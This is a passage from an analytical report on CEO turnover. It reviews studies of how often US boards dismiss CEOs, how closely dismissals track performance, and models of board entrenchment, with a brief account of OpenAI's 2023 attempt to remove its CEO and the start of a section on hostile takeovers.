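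Boards seem to make some mistakes by responding to share price movements that carry no information about the underlying business. In *Do Directors Respond to Stock Mispricing?*, Goldman (2023) studied 1,573 US companies and found that a fall of one standard deviation in this part of the share price raised the likelihood of CEO turnover by 10 percent. Succession plans may help, since *Changing of the Guards* found that companies with them relied mainly on company-specific information when dismissing a CEO.

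Fee and colleagues doubt that there is an industry effect to explain. They found no convincing evidence of one in almost all the models they tried. In *Luck and CEO Turnover*, a summary of their work, they say that the effect appears only when researchers rely on press reports to identify dismissals, give a lot of weight to extreme share returns, and also use certain nonlinear models. The bias in press reports could extend to whole industries in a slump, and a few huge price swings can dominate an average.

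Press bias alone probably doesn't explain Jenter and Kanaan's result. If reporters had relabelled ordinary exits as ousters in bad times, exits classed as voluntary should have become rarer. According to the appendix, they hardly changed in the year after poor industry returns. But the result still depends on many other modelling choices, so it can't support the claim that boards routinely fire good CEOs for bad luck. The evidence that boards respond to a company's own performance is much stronger.

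### Listed and private companies

*CEO Turnover–Performance Sensitivity in Private Firms* (Gao, Harford and Li, 2017) found that CEO departures were less sensitive to performance in large private US companies than in listed ones. It covered 2001 to 2011 and used 3,815 departures from listed companies and 490 from private ones. Ownership was more concentrated in the private companies. Their five largest outside shareholders owned 49 percent of the average company, compared with 18 percent for listed companies. If sensitivity measured how firmly owners controlled managers, it should have been higher in the private companies. Private companies also changed their CEOs less often, at a rate of 7.9 percent a year compared with 9.6 percent for listed companies.

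The listed companies also reacted more strongly to poor results. A 9-point fall in return on assets (operating profit as a percentage of assets) raised the probability of a CEO's departure by 1.5 percentage points at a listed company and 0.9 points at a private one. Across the whole sample, CEO departures were less sensitive to return on assets at companies with large outside shareholders.

These private companies were unusual because most had to file accounts with the US securities regulator, as they had enough shareholders or public debt to require it. A family firm with three owners wouldn't be in the data. An earlier study of the *Forbes* list of large private companies found no difference in sensitivity, but it covered fewer companies and a different period.

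Gao and colleagues tested several explanations, including less reliable accounts at private companies, a smaller choice of replacements, and CEOs who owned more of the company, but the gap remained. How long shareholders planned to hold their shares did seem to matter. Among listed companies, those with the most short-term investors replaced their CEOs more often and reacted more sharply to poor results than those with the fewest.

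Gao and colleagues then tested whether the quicker dismissals improved performance by matching each company that changed its CEO with a similar one that didn't. A year later, private companies that had changed CEOs had a return on assets 3.5 percentage points higher than their matches, compared with 2.3 points higher for listed companies. Among listed companies, the gain was 3.2 points where short-term investors were scarce and 1.3 points where they were common. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that listed companies sometimes fire CEOs too early, but acknowledge that it isn't conclusive.

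Private owners' gains may be larger because they dismiss CEOs only in the clearest cases. That would raise their average improvement per dismissal even if they also kept some CEOs they should have replaced. A listed company that dismisses more readily will replace more borderline CEOs, which lowers its average improvement but may still leave it better off overall. The comparison doesn't show which group is closer to the right number of dismissals.

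Owners who watch a company closely may also have less need to react to its published results. Gao and colleagues cite Cornelli and Karakaş's work on British companies that private equity funds bought and took off the stock market. Both CEO turnover and its sensitivity to performance fell after the purchase, although the new owners had far more power over the CEO than scattered shareholders had. Cornelli and Karakaş concluded that the funds had better inside information and could give a CEO more time.

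Fisman and colleagues (2014), in *Governance and CEO Turnover*, suggest that strong pressure from less-informed shareholders can lead a board to make mistakes when deciding whether to fire a CEO. Rules that protect managers can keep a bad CEO in office, but they can also let a board keep a good one when investors misread a year's results. In the second case, keeping the CEO would lower the measured sensitivity of turnover to performance and leave shareholders better off.

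## Long-run data: CEO turnover from the 1970s to 2026

News stories about CEO turnover often treat three separate claims as one: that more CEOs are leaving, that boards are dismissing more of them, and that dismissals follow poor performance more closely than they used to. Each can be true without the others. For example, if the boards of 1,000 companies dismiss 20 CEOs a year, 15 from the worse-performing half and 5 from the better half, the chance of dismissal is 3 percent in the worse half and 1 percent in the better half. If a large generation of CEOs then reaches retirement age, departures rise but dismissals don't. If boards begin to dismiss 25 CEOs from the worse half and 15 from the better half, dismissals double, but the gap between the halves stays at 2 percentage points. If boards still dismiss 20 CEOs but take them all from the worse half, the gap doubles to 4 points.

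Nobody has counted CEO departures in the same way from the 1970s to the present. A long series therefore has to combine studies that cover different companies and define turnover differently, and these differences create some of the apparent trends.

### How often CEOs leave

Kaplan and Minton (2006), in *How Has CEO Turnover Changed*, followed the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by sales, from 1992 to 2005. Each spring they checked whether each company had the same CEO as a year before. They called a change internal if the company was still listed on the stock market, and external if it had merged, gone bankrupt or been delisted. When a company was acquired, they counted an external change even if the buyer kept the CEO on in a lesser job, because such CEOs usually lost pay and power.

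The paper also calls internal turnover "board driven", which is misleading because the category covers every change of CEO at a surviving company, including ordinary retirements. Kaplan and Minton estimate that only 15 to 25 percent of these changes were forced.

They quote figures for earlier decades from the economist Kevin Murphy and colleagues, covering large companies on the *Forbes* lists. The recruitment firm Spencer Stuart counted new CEOs in the S&P 1500 for the most recent year. The table combines the three sources and converts Spencer Stuart's counts into percentages of the companies in each index.

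| Years | Companies | Internal turnover, % a year | Internal and external turnover, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | *Forbes* lists | 10.2 | – |
| 1980s | *Forbes* lists | 10.0 | – |
| 1990s | *Forbes* lists | 11.3 | – |
| 1992–1997 | Fortune 500 | 10.3 | 12.7 |
| 1998–2005 | Fortune 500 | 12.8 | 16.5 |
| 2025 | S&P 500 | 11.8 | – |
| 2025 | S&P 1500 | 11.2 | – |

Joining the *Forbes* and Fortune 500 data in the 1990s seems sound, since their figures for internal turnover are close where they overlap. Internal turnover rose by about a quarter, from 10.2 percent in the 1970s to 12.8 percent in 1998–2005.

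People often quote a much larger increase. The 2012 version of Kaplan and Minton's paper, with data to 2007, put total turnover at 15.8 percent a year, and at 16.8 percent from 2000. In *Executive Compensation and Corporate Governance in the United States*, Kaplan says that one in six Fortune 500 CEOs now loses the job each year, compared with one in ten in the 1970s. But only the one-in-six figure includes takeovers and bankruptcies.

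The omission matters most for the 1980s, when takeovers were common. Ma and Shleifer count 143 Fortune 500 companies that lost their independence in that decade, or nearly 3 percent a year. Adding that to the internal rate of 10.0 percent gives a total of about 13 percent, roughly the same as in 1992–1997. This estimate is rough because it mixes two lists of companies, but it suggests that the total rate was flat for some time before it rose in the late 1990s.

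Annual turnover also varies widely around the averages. Kaplan and Minton's total turnover rate reached 25.0 percent in 2000 and fell to 6.4 percent in 2003, so a trend based on two single years depends heavily on which years are compared.

CEO turnover in 2025 was high only by recent standards. According to Spencer Stuart's *2025 S&P 1500 CEO Transitions* (2026), 168 S&P 1500 companies named new CEOs in 2025, the most since 2010. That is 11.2 percent of the index, slightly below the 11.7 percent average that Jenter and Lewellen found for a similar group of companies between 1993 and 2011. CEOs who left in 2025 had served an average of 8.5 years, down from a peak of 10.3 years in 2021 but above the 8.1 years of 2019. Full-year figures for 2026 don't exist yet.

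Recruiters' counts also differ. Russell Reynolds Associates' *Shorter Runways, Higher Stakes* reports a record 234 CEO departures in 2025 at companies in leading share indexes around the world, up 16 percent from 2024. It reports 59 departures in the S&P 500, compared with 58 in 2024. Spencer Stuart counted 59 new S&P 500 CEOs in 2025, an 11 percent increase, which implies about 53 in 2024. The most likely reason for the difference is that Russell Reynolds counts departures while Spencer Stuart counts appointments, and a company can lose its CEO in one year and name a permanent successor in the next.

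The two reports seem to show opposite trends in technology. Russell Reynolds reports that departures of technology CEOs halved, from 40 to 20, while Spencer Stuart reports that new CEO appointments in technology, media and telecommunications nearly doubled, from 18 to 33. Both may be right, because Russell Reynolds covers large companies worldwide and Spencer Stuart covers American companies of all sizes, but reading only one would give the wrong idea about the industry.

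The record in the Russell Reynolds data may also be partly a result of the firm's method. For years before 2023, it counted departures only at companies that were in each index in March 2023. This excludes companies that had left the index by then, often because they had shrunk or a competitor had bought them. Companies that do well enough to stay in an index probably change CEOs less often, so the early counts are likely too low and the increase since then too large. Both firms also earn fees from boards that need a new CEO, which gives them some reason to emphasize how fast CEOs are leaving.

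### How often boards dismiss them

The evidence for a long-run rise in dismissals is stronger. *Internal Monitoring Mechanisms and CEO Turnover* (Huson, Parrino and Starks, 2001) examined departures from 1971 to 1994 and found that forced exits became more frequent and that boards chose successors from outside the company more often. Outside appointments are relevant to redirection as well as removal, because a board that wants a new strategy has a reason to hire from outside. *Managerial Succession and Firm Performance* (Huson, Malatesta and Parrino, 2002) found that companies' accounting results worsened relative to other firms before a change of CEO and improved afterwards, with larger improvements under outsiders.

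The increase continued after 1994. *The executive turnover risk premium* (Peters and Wagner, 2008) describes a dramatic rise in forced turnover over the previous 15 years. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton (later Booz & Company) surveyed the world's 2,500 largest listed companies each year. *Boards flex their muscles as CEO turnover stays high* (Amble, 2007) reports that one in eight departing CEOs in the survey was forced out in 1995 and nearly one in three in 2006. Over the same period, total turnover grew by 59 percent and performance-related turnover by 318 percent.

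The management magazine strategy+business, which published the surveys, put forced turnover in 2006 at 4.6 percent of companies. Amble's growth rate implies about 1.1 percent for 1995. The figures are global, so they don't show how much of the increase took place in the United States. Some of the increase may reflect better press coverage of dismissals.

For the years since 2017, the most detailed American figures come from exechange's Push-out Score, which rates each departure from 0 to 10. The score is the number of these nine criteria that the departure meets:

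- an oddly constructed announcement
- peculiar wording
- an unusual age for leaving
- short notice
- short tenure
- a poor share price
- no clear reason given
- difficult circumstances at the company
- problems with the succession

An openly forced exit, such as a termination for cause, automatically scores 10. Exechange treats scores of 8 or more as dismissals. Narasimhan's exit from Starbucks met all nine criteria and scored 9.

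By this measure, the share of CEO departures that were forced has varied widely over time in the Russell 3000, an index of the 3,000 largest US-traded companies.

| Year | Forced, % of departures |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 18.7 |
| 2018 | 36.8 |
| 2019 | 35.3 |
| 2020 | 25.3 |
| 2021 | 21.9 |
| 2022 | 32.4 |
| 2023 | 40.0 |
| 2024 | 41.6 |
| 2025 | 39.8 |

Exechange counted 48 forced exits in 2017 and 134 in 2024. Dividing these counts by each year's forced share implies about 257 total departures in 2017 and 322 in 2024, so departures rose by a quarter while forced exits nearly tripled. If the forced share had stayed at its 2017 level, there would have been about 60 forced exits in 2024.

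But 2017 was an unusually quiet year, so any comparison that starts there will show a large increase. The 2025 figure is only 3 percentage points higher than the figure for 2018. A share of around 40 percent is also not new. PLANSPONSOR's *CEOs Still Being Shown the C-Suite Door* reports that Booz classed 39 percent of departures in the United States and Canada as involuntary in 2002 and 31 percent in 2003. Booz and exechange use different definitions, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't support the idea that boards today are harsher than ever. The 134 dismissals in 2024 equaled about 4.5 percent of the Russell 3000, close to Booz's worldwide rate for 2006.

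Exechange offers an explanation for each swing, including the MeToo movement in 2018, the pandemic in 2020 and generative AI in 2024. A drop in dismissals during the pandemic makes sense, since few boards would want to search for a new CEO during an emergency. The other explanations are guesses made after the fact, and the score is not a test of them.

The score also depends partly on the share price. In a bad year for shares, more departing CEOs will meet the share price criterion, and some who would have scored 7 will score 8 and count as dismissed. Using the score to test whether dismissals follow poor performance would therefore be circular, as it partly is with press reports. Exechange's algorithm for interpreting company announcements is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily remove the share price criterion and recalculate the results. The data also leave out interim CEOs and exits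 through mergers, so they exclude managers who lose their jobs in a takeover.

### Whether dismissals follow performance more closely

Forced CEO turnover rose between 1971 and 1994, but Huson and colleagues found no significant change in how strongly it depended on company performance. Boards' internal governance changed substantially over those years, so a reformer might have expected the link to strengthen.

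Kaplan and Minton did find a stronger link in later years. They split performance into three parts: the company's share return compared with its industry, the industry's return compared with the market, and the market's own return. The figures below show how much the yearly chance of an internal departure rose in 1998–2005 when each part fell by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation.

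| Part of performance | Size of the fall, percentage points | Rise in chance of departure, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Company against industry | 38 | 3.5 |
| Industry against market | 22.5 | 2.1 |
| Whole market | 18 | 2.9 |

These effects are sizeable relative to the average internal turnover rate of 12.8 percent. In 1992–1997, the market's return had no statistically detectable effect, and the other two links were weaker. External turnover wasn't significantly related to any of the three in either period. Kaplan and Minton suggest that boards, perhaps pushed by large shareholders, had taken on a job that hostile bidders did in the 1980s, replacing managers in struggling industries.

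The result for the whole market is the least secure because it depends on only eight annual returns, several of them from the boom and crash around 2000. Kaplan and Minton also counted retirements, so their evidence shows that departures became more sensitive to performance, but not that dismissals did.

In its report on the Booz survey for 2007, the magazine strategy+business said that boards had become somewhat more likely to dismiss CEOs since 2000, but it found no sign that they were rushing to fire them over poor short-term results. Even the CEOs with the worst results were unlikely to lose their jobs quickly. The magazine attributed most of the increase in dismissals to conflicts within boards.

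Any strengthening around 2000 doesn't seem to have continued. In *Under Pressure*, Bates, Becher and Wilson (2025) studied US companies from 2003 to 2019 and found that the sensitivity of CEO turnover to performance stayed roughly stable. But they found that the likelihood of independent directors leaving after poor share returns rose from 15 percent in the mid-2000s to 26 percent by the late 2010s.

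The 15 and 26 percent are almost certainly relative increases in a director's chance of leaving, not percentage points. An earlier version of the research, *Performance-Based Turnover on Corporate Boards* (Bates, Becher and Wilson, 2016), found that 7.6 percent of outside directors left each year between 2000 and 2011. Being at a company in the bottom quarter of its industry for share returns raised that chance by only 1.0 percentage point, or about 13 percent of the usual rate. On a base of 7.6 percent, increases of 15 and 26 percent would mean that poor returns added about 1.1 points in the mid-2000s and 2.0 points by the late 2010s. The effect of poor returns nearly doubled, but most directors of poorly performing companies still kept their seats.

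The same research found that the sensitivity of directors' departures to their own company's performance rose almost fourfold from 2000 to 2005, while the overall departure rate did not change. Counting departures alone would therefore have missed the change. The increase was greater at companies with an active large shareholder, as one would expect if owners were behind it. Directors who left after poor performance were also less likely to find another board seat, so it's unlikely that most of them left for something better.

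The link between CEO turnover and firm performance seems to have strengthened again since 2017. HCAMag's *New report finds growing connection between CEO turnover, firm performance* gives figures from the Conference Board, a business research group. Among S&P 500 companies that changed CEOs, the share with shareholder returns in the bottom quarter rose from 30 percent in 2017 to 42 percent in 2024. In the Russell 3000, it rose from 29 to 45 percent. If performance did not affect turnover, the share would be about 25 percent in both years.

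These shares imply that a company in the bottom quarter of the S&P 500 was about 1.3 times as likely as other companies to change its CEO in 2017, and about 2.2 times as likely in 2024. With fewer than 60 changes a year, though, the whole increase comes from six or seven companies and could be chance. The Russell 3000 figures cover several hundred changes, so chance is unlikely to explain them. But they compare only two years, one of which, 2017, was calm, and they don't separate dismissals from retirements.

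Changes in board membership might account for some of the increase. A paper summarised in *Board Composition* (2026), a post on a corporate law website, found that boards with new directors were more likely to replace the CEO after weak performance. The new directors may not be the cause, since unhappy shareholders may demand new directors and a new CEO at the same time.

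## Theory and estimated models: what a low dismissal rate can mean

Boards rarely fire a CEO, even though dismissals have risen since the 1970s. Studies that rely on press reports usually class about 2 to 3 percent of American CEOs as fired each year. The rate could be this low even if owners had a great deal of control, though critics of boards take it as a sign that they have little.

How often boards dismiss CEOs depends on how often CEOs fail, how often boards notice, and how often they act on what they notice. Leaving aside mistaken dismissals,

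intervention rate = P(failure) × P(detection) × P(action),

where P(detection) is the chance that a board notices a failure, and P(action) is the chance that it then dismisses the CEO. The table compares two invented groups of companies.

| | Strong control | Weak control |
|---|---|---|
| CEOs who fail each year | 3% | 30% |
| Failures the board notices | 90% | 40% |
| Noticed failures it acts on | 80% | 18% |
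| CEOs dismissed each year | 2.16% | 2.16% |
| Failures that end in dismissal | 72% | 7.2% |

With 1,000 companies in each group, both groups would dismiss about 22 CEOs a year. Boards with strong control would leave about 8 failing CEOs in office, and boards with weak control about 278. To tell the groups apart, a researcher would need to count failures as well as dismissals. Researchers try to do this by regressing departures on share returns, using poor returns as a sign of failure. But returns also reflect luck, and they can't show the failures that fear of dismissal prevented.

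### Anticipated reactions

A CEO who expects to be dismissed after failing has a reason to avoid failure, but the table leaves this out by treating the three probabilities as unrelated. Suppose that 30 percent of CEOs would fail each year if boards did nothing, and that the failure rate falls linearly to zero as the share of failures that boards punish with dismissal, s, rises from 0 to 1. The dismissal rate is then 30% × s × (1 − s).

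If boards punish a tenth of failures, 27 percent of CEOs fail and 2.7 percent lose their jobs. If boards punish half, 15 percent fail and 7.5 percent lose their jobs. If boards punish nine-tenths, only 3 percent fail and 2.7 percent again lose their jobs. The straight-line relationship between punishment and failure is arbitrary, but the dismissal rate will rise and then fall whenever a strong enough threat prevents most failures. The long-run increase in dismissals could therefore mean that boards' control rose from weak to moderate or fell from strong to moderate.

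The political scientist Carl Friedrich called the underlying idea the rule of anticipated reactions in *Constitutional Government and Politics* (1937). People adjust their behaviour to what they expect someone more powerful to do about it. A minister who expects parliament to reject a bill may never introduce it. Parliament has then influenced the minister, but a count of votes would not show it.

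Political scientists later debated this problem in the case of the US Congress, which creates federal agencies and sets their budgets but seldom punishes them. Many observers concluded that Congress did not control the agencies. Barry Weingast and Mark Moran replied in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (1983) that Congress would look just as inactive if the agencies obeyed it for fear of the consequences.

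They tested this on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. The FTC pursued businesses aggressively in the 1970s, and Congress restricted its powers around 1980. Weingast and Moran argued that the FTC had been doing what its Senate subcommittee wanted until the subcommittee's membership changed, whereas the usual account was that Congress had finally taken control of an agency that had been acting on its own. They found that the kinds of cases the FTC brought shifted with the voting records of the subcommittee's members.

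Terry Moe argued in *An Assessment of the Positive Theory of "Congressional Dominance"* (1987) that Weingast and Moran had paid too little attention to other influences on the FTC, including its own staff and the president, who appoints its commissioners. If the same political mood affected both the FTC and the subcommittee, their views would move together even if neither controlled the other.

Moe's caution is important because an owner who never intervenes can always say that the agent anticipated the owner's reaction, so there was no need to. Weingast and Moran's approach at least makes this claim testable, which counting sanctions alone does not. The researcher finds a time when the principal's wishes changed and checks whether the agent's behaviour followed without a sanction.

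### Why a loyal board might rarely fire anyone

A low dismissal rate can occur without either a strong threat or a weak board. Hermalin and Weisbach (2017), in *Assessing Managerial Ability*, present a simple model in which the board cares only about shareholders. It hires a CEO of unknown ability and then receives a signal, such as a year's profit, that reflects both ability and luck. The board uses the signal to estimate the CEO's ability, giving it less weight the noisier it is. Replacing the CEO costs k, and the successor's expected ability is average. The board should therefore fire the CEO only if it estimates their ability to be more than k below average.

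Suppose that k equals one standard deviation of ability, so that about 16 percent of CEOs are bad enough to be worth replacing. The model implies that the board fires 7.9 percent of CEOs if luck has the same variance as ability, but only 1.3 percent if luck has four times the variance. The board is equally loyal in both cases, but when the evidence is noisier, it is less often sure enough to replace the CEO.

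Evidence about CEOs at real companies seems to be very noisy. Lyman, in *Reputation, Entrenchment, and Dynamic Managerial Incentives*, estimates that differences between CEOs account for 2.9 percent of the variation in company profitability, lasting differences between companies account for 68 percent, and chance accounts for most of the rest. By these estimates, the share of a board's initial uncertainty about its CEO that remains after t years is about 1 / (1 + 0.098t), which is roughly two-thirds after five years and 40 percent after fifteen.

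This slow learning is expensive. Lyman estimates that a CEO at the 95th percentile of ability generates $155 million a year more at a median-sized company than one at the 5th percentile.

Careful hiring also lowers the dismissal rate, because a board that chooses well has fewer mistakes to correct. Remesal (*How Important are Dismissals in CEO Incentives?*, 2018) estimated that among the smallest quarter of companies, those with more independent directors dismissed 2.0 percent of their CEOs a year, compared with 5.0 percent at those with fewer. Better hiring could explain the difference, but Remesal notes that independent directors might also avoid dismissals to protect their own reputations.

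Some CEOs leave for other reasons before the board has cause to fire them. In Remesal's full sample, the model implies that boards dismiss about 16 percent of CEOs within 20 years of their appointment. If nobody retired or moved to another job, the figure would be about 33 percent.

Pay can also partly replace the threat of dismissal, because a CEO who holds a lot of the company's stock loses money when its results are bad. Hermalin and Weisbach point out that when a board can judge its CEO more accurately, the risk of dismissal rises, and candidates want more pay to accept that risk. Shareholders may therefore prefer to know less about their CEO and pay less.

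### Taylor's estimate of entrenchment

Taylor (2010), in *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, asked how costly a dismissal would have to be to explain why boards order so few of them. The data covered departures between 1970 and 2006 at companies on the *Forbes* lists of CEO pay. Taylor classified them using *Wall Street Journal* stories and found that boards fired about 2 percent of CEOs a year. Knowledge at Wharton, a magazine published by Taylor's business school, describes the model, which works roughly like this:

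1. The board hires a CEO without knowing their ability.
2. Each year, it sees the company's profitability relative to its industry. It also has information that isn't in the accounts, such as how the CEO spends their time and how new projects are going.
3. It uses this evidence to update its estimate of the CEO's ability.
4. It fires the CEO if the expected gain from a successor is greater than the cost of the change.

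Part of the cost falls on shareholders as severance pay, search fees and the disruption that follows a change of CEO. The rest is personal to directors, such as stress and the loss of an ally. Taylor calls this personal part entrenchment.

Taylor estimated the two parts by finding the values that made the model's dismissals and profits resemble the real ones. Profits around the time of a departure indicate how much changing CEOs costs the company. The low dismissal rate indicates the total cost that directors act on. The difference between these two costs is entrenchment.

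Taylor found that the average board behaved as if replacing the CEO cost shareholders at least $200 million. Most of that amount reflected entrenchment. Removing entrenchment would raise shareholder value by 3 percent if nothing else changed.

Press accounts give much larger costs. Knowledge at Wharton reports $1.3 billion per dismissal, of which $300 million is real costs and $1 billion is entrenchment. The $200 million and $1.3 billion figures probably describe companies of different sizes. Remesal reports Taylor's estimate as about 6 percent of a company's assets, which would be $200 million at a company with $3.3 billion in assets and $1.3 billion at one with about $22 billion. The $200 million figure is also a lower bound.

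The $1 billion measures how reluctant directors are to fire a CEO, not what shareholders lose each time a board does so. The 3 percent measures what that reluctance costs shareholders. Knowledge at Wharton reports that without entrenchment, the model's dismissal rate would rise from 2 to 13 percent a year, but profitability would rise by only 0.5 percent. Bad CEOs would still do damage before their boards identified them, and companies would pay for more changes of CEO. Boards already fire the worst CEOs, so the extra dismissals would mostly remove CEOs who were poor but not terrible.

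Some jobs do have dismissal rates as high as 13 percent. *Should more CEOs be fired?* (Bloxham 2011) cites a 1999 study which found that 15.5 percent of mutual fund managers were forced out each year. But a fund manager's results are easier to compare with those of rivals than a CEO's are, and replacing a fund manager probably causes less disruption.

Firing a CEO does seem to harm directors personally. Bloxham describes how HP's board forced out its CEO, Mark Hurd, over ethics violations, after which the next CEO, Leo Apotheker, and a new chairman asked for directors to volunteer to resign. *Sacking a CEO can harm a board director's career* (Board Agenda, 2025) describes research which found that a forced exit can hurt directors' reputations, because it can suggest that they failed to monitor the CEO.

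But in Taylor's data, entrenchment was weaker after 1990 than before, and it was about zero in the larger half of the S&P 500. The boards of those companies were firing CEOs about as often as shareholders should have wanted.

### Adding pay and deterrence

In Taylor's model, firing a CEO helps shareholders only by bringing in someone better. Remesal's model instead assumes that all CEOs are equally able, so dismissal matters only as a threat. The CEO can secretly divert some of the company's cash. To discourage this, investors promise future pay that grows after good results and shrinks after bad ones. They can't make the CEO pay money back, so once a series of bad years has reduced the promised pay to zero, dismissal is the only punishment left.

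Remesal fitted this model to data on 4,098 CEOs who took office between 1993 and 2013. The model uses patterns in departures, pay and profits, rather than press reports, to estimate how many CEOs were dismissed and how many left for reasons unrelated to performance. About 11.1 percent of CEOs left each year, including an estimated 1.2 percent who were dismissed. The estimated cost of replacing a CEO is 3.4 percent of assets, or $64 million for the median company. That percentage is a little over half of Taylor's estimate, but its margin of error runs from 1.4 to 5.4 percent.

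Remesal then simulated a lower cost of replacing a CEO. Large companies with fewer independent directors could cut incentive pay by nearly 30 percent if replacing a CEO cost them only as much as it costs large companies with more independent directors. Their CEOs would behave just as well for less money because the threat of dismissal would be more credible. The dismissal rate would change relatively little, so the threat can become much stronger without many more dismissals.

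Remesal also concludes that dismissal threats now play only a small part in motivating CEOs, who respond mainly to pay. The two findings are compatible because replacing a CEO is expensive today, while the simulation assumes it is cheap. Neither is direct evidence of deterrence, because the model assumes that CEOs respond to threats. A formal test rejects the model's fit for the full sample and for the largest quarter of companies, though not for the smallest quarter, so the simulation for large companies is better treated as an illustration of what is possible than as a measurement.

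Lyman's model combines Taylor's, in which boards learn about their CEO's ability, with Remesal's, in which the CEO can divert cash. In Lyman's data, which run from the mid-1990s to 2019, about 3 percent of CEOs are fired each year. Lyman finds that boards act as if a dismissal costs 4.4 percent of assets, when the financial cost is only 0.7 percent.

In Lyman's model, average CEO pay would be 9.1 percent lower without entrenchment, because companies could rely more on the threat of dismissal and less on performance pay. Entrenchment adds about $907,000 a year to the pay of CEOs in the top fifth by ability and $45,000 to the pay of those in the bottom fifth, because the most able CEOs earn the most performance pay. CEOs were somewhat less entrenched at companies with more independent boards, but the difference was not statistically significant.

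| Model | CEOs dismissed each year | Cost boards act on, % of assets | Main explanation for the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 2% | about 6 | Mostly entrenchment |
| Remesal | 1.2% | 3.4 | Entrenchment and other obstacles, not separated |
| Lyman | 3% | 4.4 | Mostly entrenchment |

### What these verdicts depend on

Taylor and Lyman both treat entrenchment as whatever remains after they subtract the company's real costs. If a model leaves out a good reason for a board to keep its CEO, it will overestimate entrenchment. For example, a higher risk of dismissal might deter talented people from becoming CEOs. Taylor told Knowledge at Wharton that fewer people would want the job and that CEOs might take fewer worthwhile risks. Earlier studies had found that when a dismissed CEO goes on to run another company, the new company is 90 percent smaller.

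Taylor also acknowledges that shareholders may accept some entrenchment in advance, for instance by appointing a friendly board to attract a talented CEO. This could be worthwhile even if they later regret being unable to remove that CEO. Taylor's model takes the board as given, so it can't show whether shareholders would gain from a rule that made boards tougher.

The models also differ on whether the threat of dismissal prevents failures. In Taylor's model, CEOs have a fixed ability and don't try harder when they might be fired, so a low dismissal rate can't be a sign that the threat has worked. In Remesal's model, the threat changes behaviour, but poor performance isn't evidence about whether the CEO is competent.

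Data on dismissals may not show which assumption is right. If all CEOs are equally able, replacing one costs money without bringing in a better one, so the share price should fall. If the board has learned that its CEO is incompetent, the price should rise. Hermalin and Weisbach explain that the price could move the opposite way in either case. A dismissal meant as a deterrent could raise it by showing investors that the board will punish failure, and a dismissal for incompetence could lower it by revealing that the company is in worse shape than investors thought.

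Taylor and Lyman both rely on press reports, which can lead them to misclassify departures. Bloxham quotes Taylor's own view that the method "probably underestimates the rate of forced CEO turnover." If boards fire more CEOs than the method detects, less reluctance to fire them is needed to explain the boards' behaviour. But some exits classed as forced probably had a cause other than performance. Jenter and Lewellen found that an exit classed as forced had an 82 percent chance of being performance induced, compared with 41 percent for an exit classed as voluntary.

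Hermalin and Weisbach's simple model gives a rough idea of how much misclassification matters. If luck varies as much as ability, a dismissal rate of 2 percent implies that boards act as if replacing a CEO were as bad as losing 1.45 standard deviations of ability. At 6.4 percent, Jenter and Lewellen's higher estimate of performance-induced turnover, the implied loss is 1.08 standard deviations, about a quarter less. So misclassification could make entrenchment look considerably larger than it is, but it probably doesn't account for all of it. Some of the CEOs in the 6.4 percent left by choice, so this correction is on the large side.

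Estimates that avoid press reports still differ widely. Remesal's figure is 1.2 percent, far below Jenter and Lewellen's 4.4 to 6.4 percent. Remesal measured performance by accounting profits and counted only departures that fit a particular theory of how investors punish bad results. Neither figure shows how often owners would act if a CEO failed.

### When insulating the board helps

All three models assume that entrenchment makes firing decisions worse for shareholders. The word often covers both a board's protection from shareholders and a CEO's protection from the board, which Fisman and colleagues treat separately. In their model, C is what directors lose by firing the CEO, and S is what they lose by going against what shareholders want.

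Suppose the average CEO has a quality of 50, C is 10 and S is 5. If directors could ignore shareholders, they would fire any CEO whose quality was below 40. Under shareholder pressure, they fire CEOs below 45 when shareholders want them gone, and only those below 35 when shareholders want them to stay. If shareholders judge quality correctly, they want every CEO below 50 gone, so their pressure usefully raises the firing threshold from 40 to 45. But if shareholders mistake luck for skill, a lucky CEO with a quality of 38 can survive while an unlucky one with a quality of 43 is fired. A board that resisted the pressure would have fired the first and kept the second.

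If antitakeover defences mainly protect bad CEOs, companies with many defences should fire only CEOs with terrible results, and the CEOs they keep should perform worse than those at companies with few defences. If the defences mainly protect boards from misguided shareholders, both the fired and the retained CEOs at well-defended companies should perform better. In either case, profits should improve more after a dismissal at well-defended companies, so we can't use that improvement to tell which explanation is right.

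Fisman and colleagues tested this on S&P 1500 companies between 1994 and 2007, using an index of 24 antitakeover provisions. At companies with more provisions, CEOs had better results, both those the board fired and those it kept. The benefits were largest where the CEO was new or the board had many independent directors. Boards protected these CEOs least, so shareholder pressure was most likely to get them fired.

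This seriously challenges the idea that more dismissals mean better governance, but it has limits. Companies choose many of their own antitakeover defences, so successful companies may have adopted more of them. The researchers also counted nearly every departure before the age of 60 as forced unless the CEO died or later ran another company in their database. They argue only that the defences may improve decisions about whether to dismiss a CEO, and don't dispute the evidence that the defences harm companies on average.

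### OpenAI's failed dismissal

All of these models assume that a board can fire its CEO if it decides to. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board removed the company's CEO, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. A nonprofit controlled the company, so investors couldn't vote on the decision, and the directors had clear formal authority to make it.

Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered Altman a job. Late on November 21, OpenAI announced an agreement for him to return. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

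The board had noticed and acted on what it considered a failure, but it couldn't make the dismissal last without employees' support. OpenAI's investors wanted Altman back, so he was not defying the people who had financed the company. The episode does show that people with no formal vote can make a dismissal too damaging to carry through, and that directors may not discover this until they try. Before that week, the absence of dismissals at OpenAI did not show whether the board had the power to make one last. A dataset that recorded only once a year whether a company still had the same CEO, as Kaplan and Minton's did, would have missed the attempt.

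## Takeover counts: how often hostile bids occur and succeed

When a board can't or won't replace a failing CEO, an outsider can buy the company and do it instead. Henry Manne, a law professor, based a theory on this possibility in his 1965 article "Mergers and the Market for Corporate Control" (extracted in *The Economic Nature of the Firm*, 2009). He assumed that a company's share price closely follows how efficiently its managers run it, so bad management lowers the price. According to Reason's *In Defense of the Corporate Coup*, the low price attracts rival managers, who pay a premium over the market price to get control and expect to profit when the company improves.

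If Manne was right, the threat of a hostile bid gives managers a reason to keep the share price up even when nobody is bidding. Hostile bids could then be rare because the threat alone is enough to make managers do this.

### Why a badly run company might attract no bid

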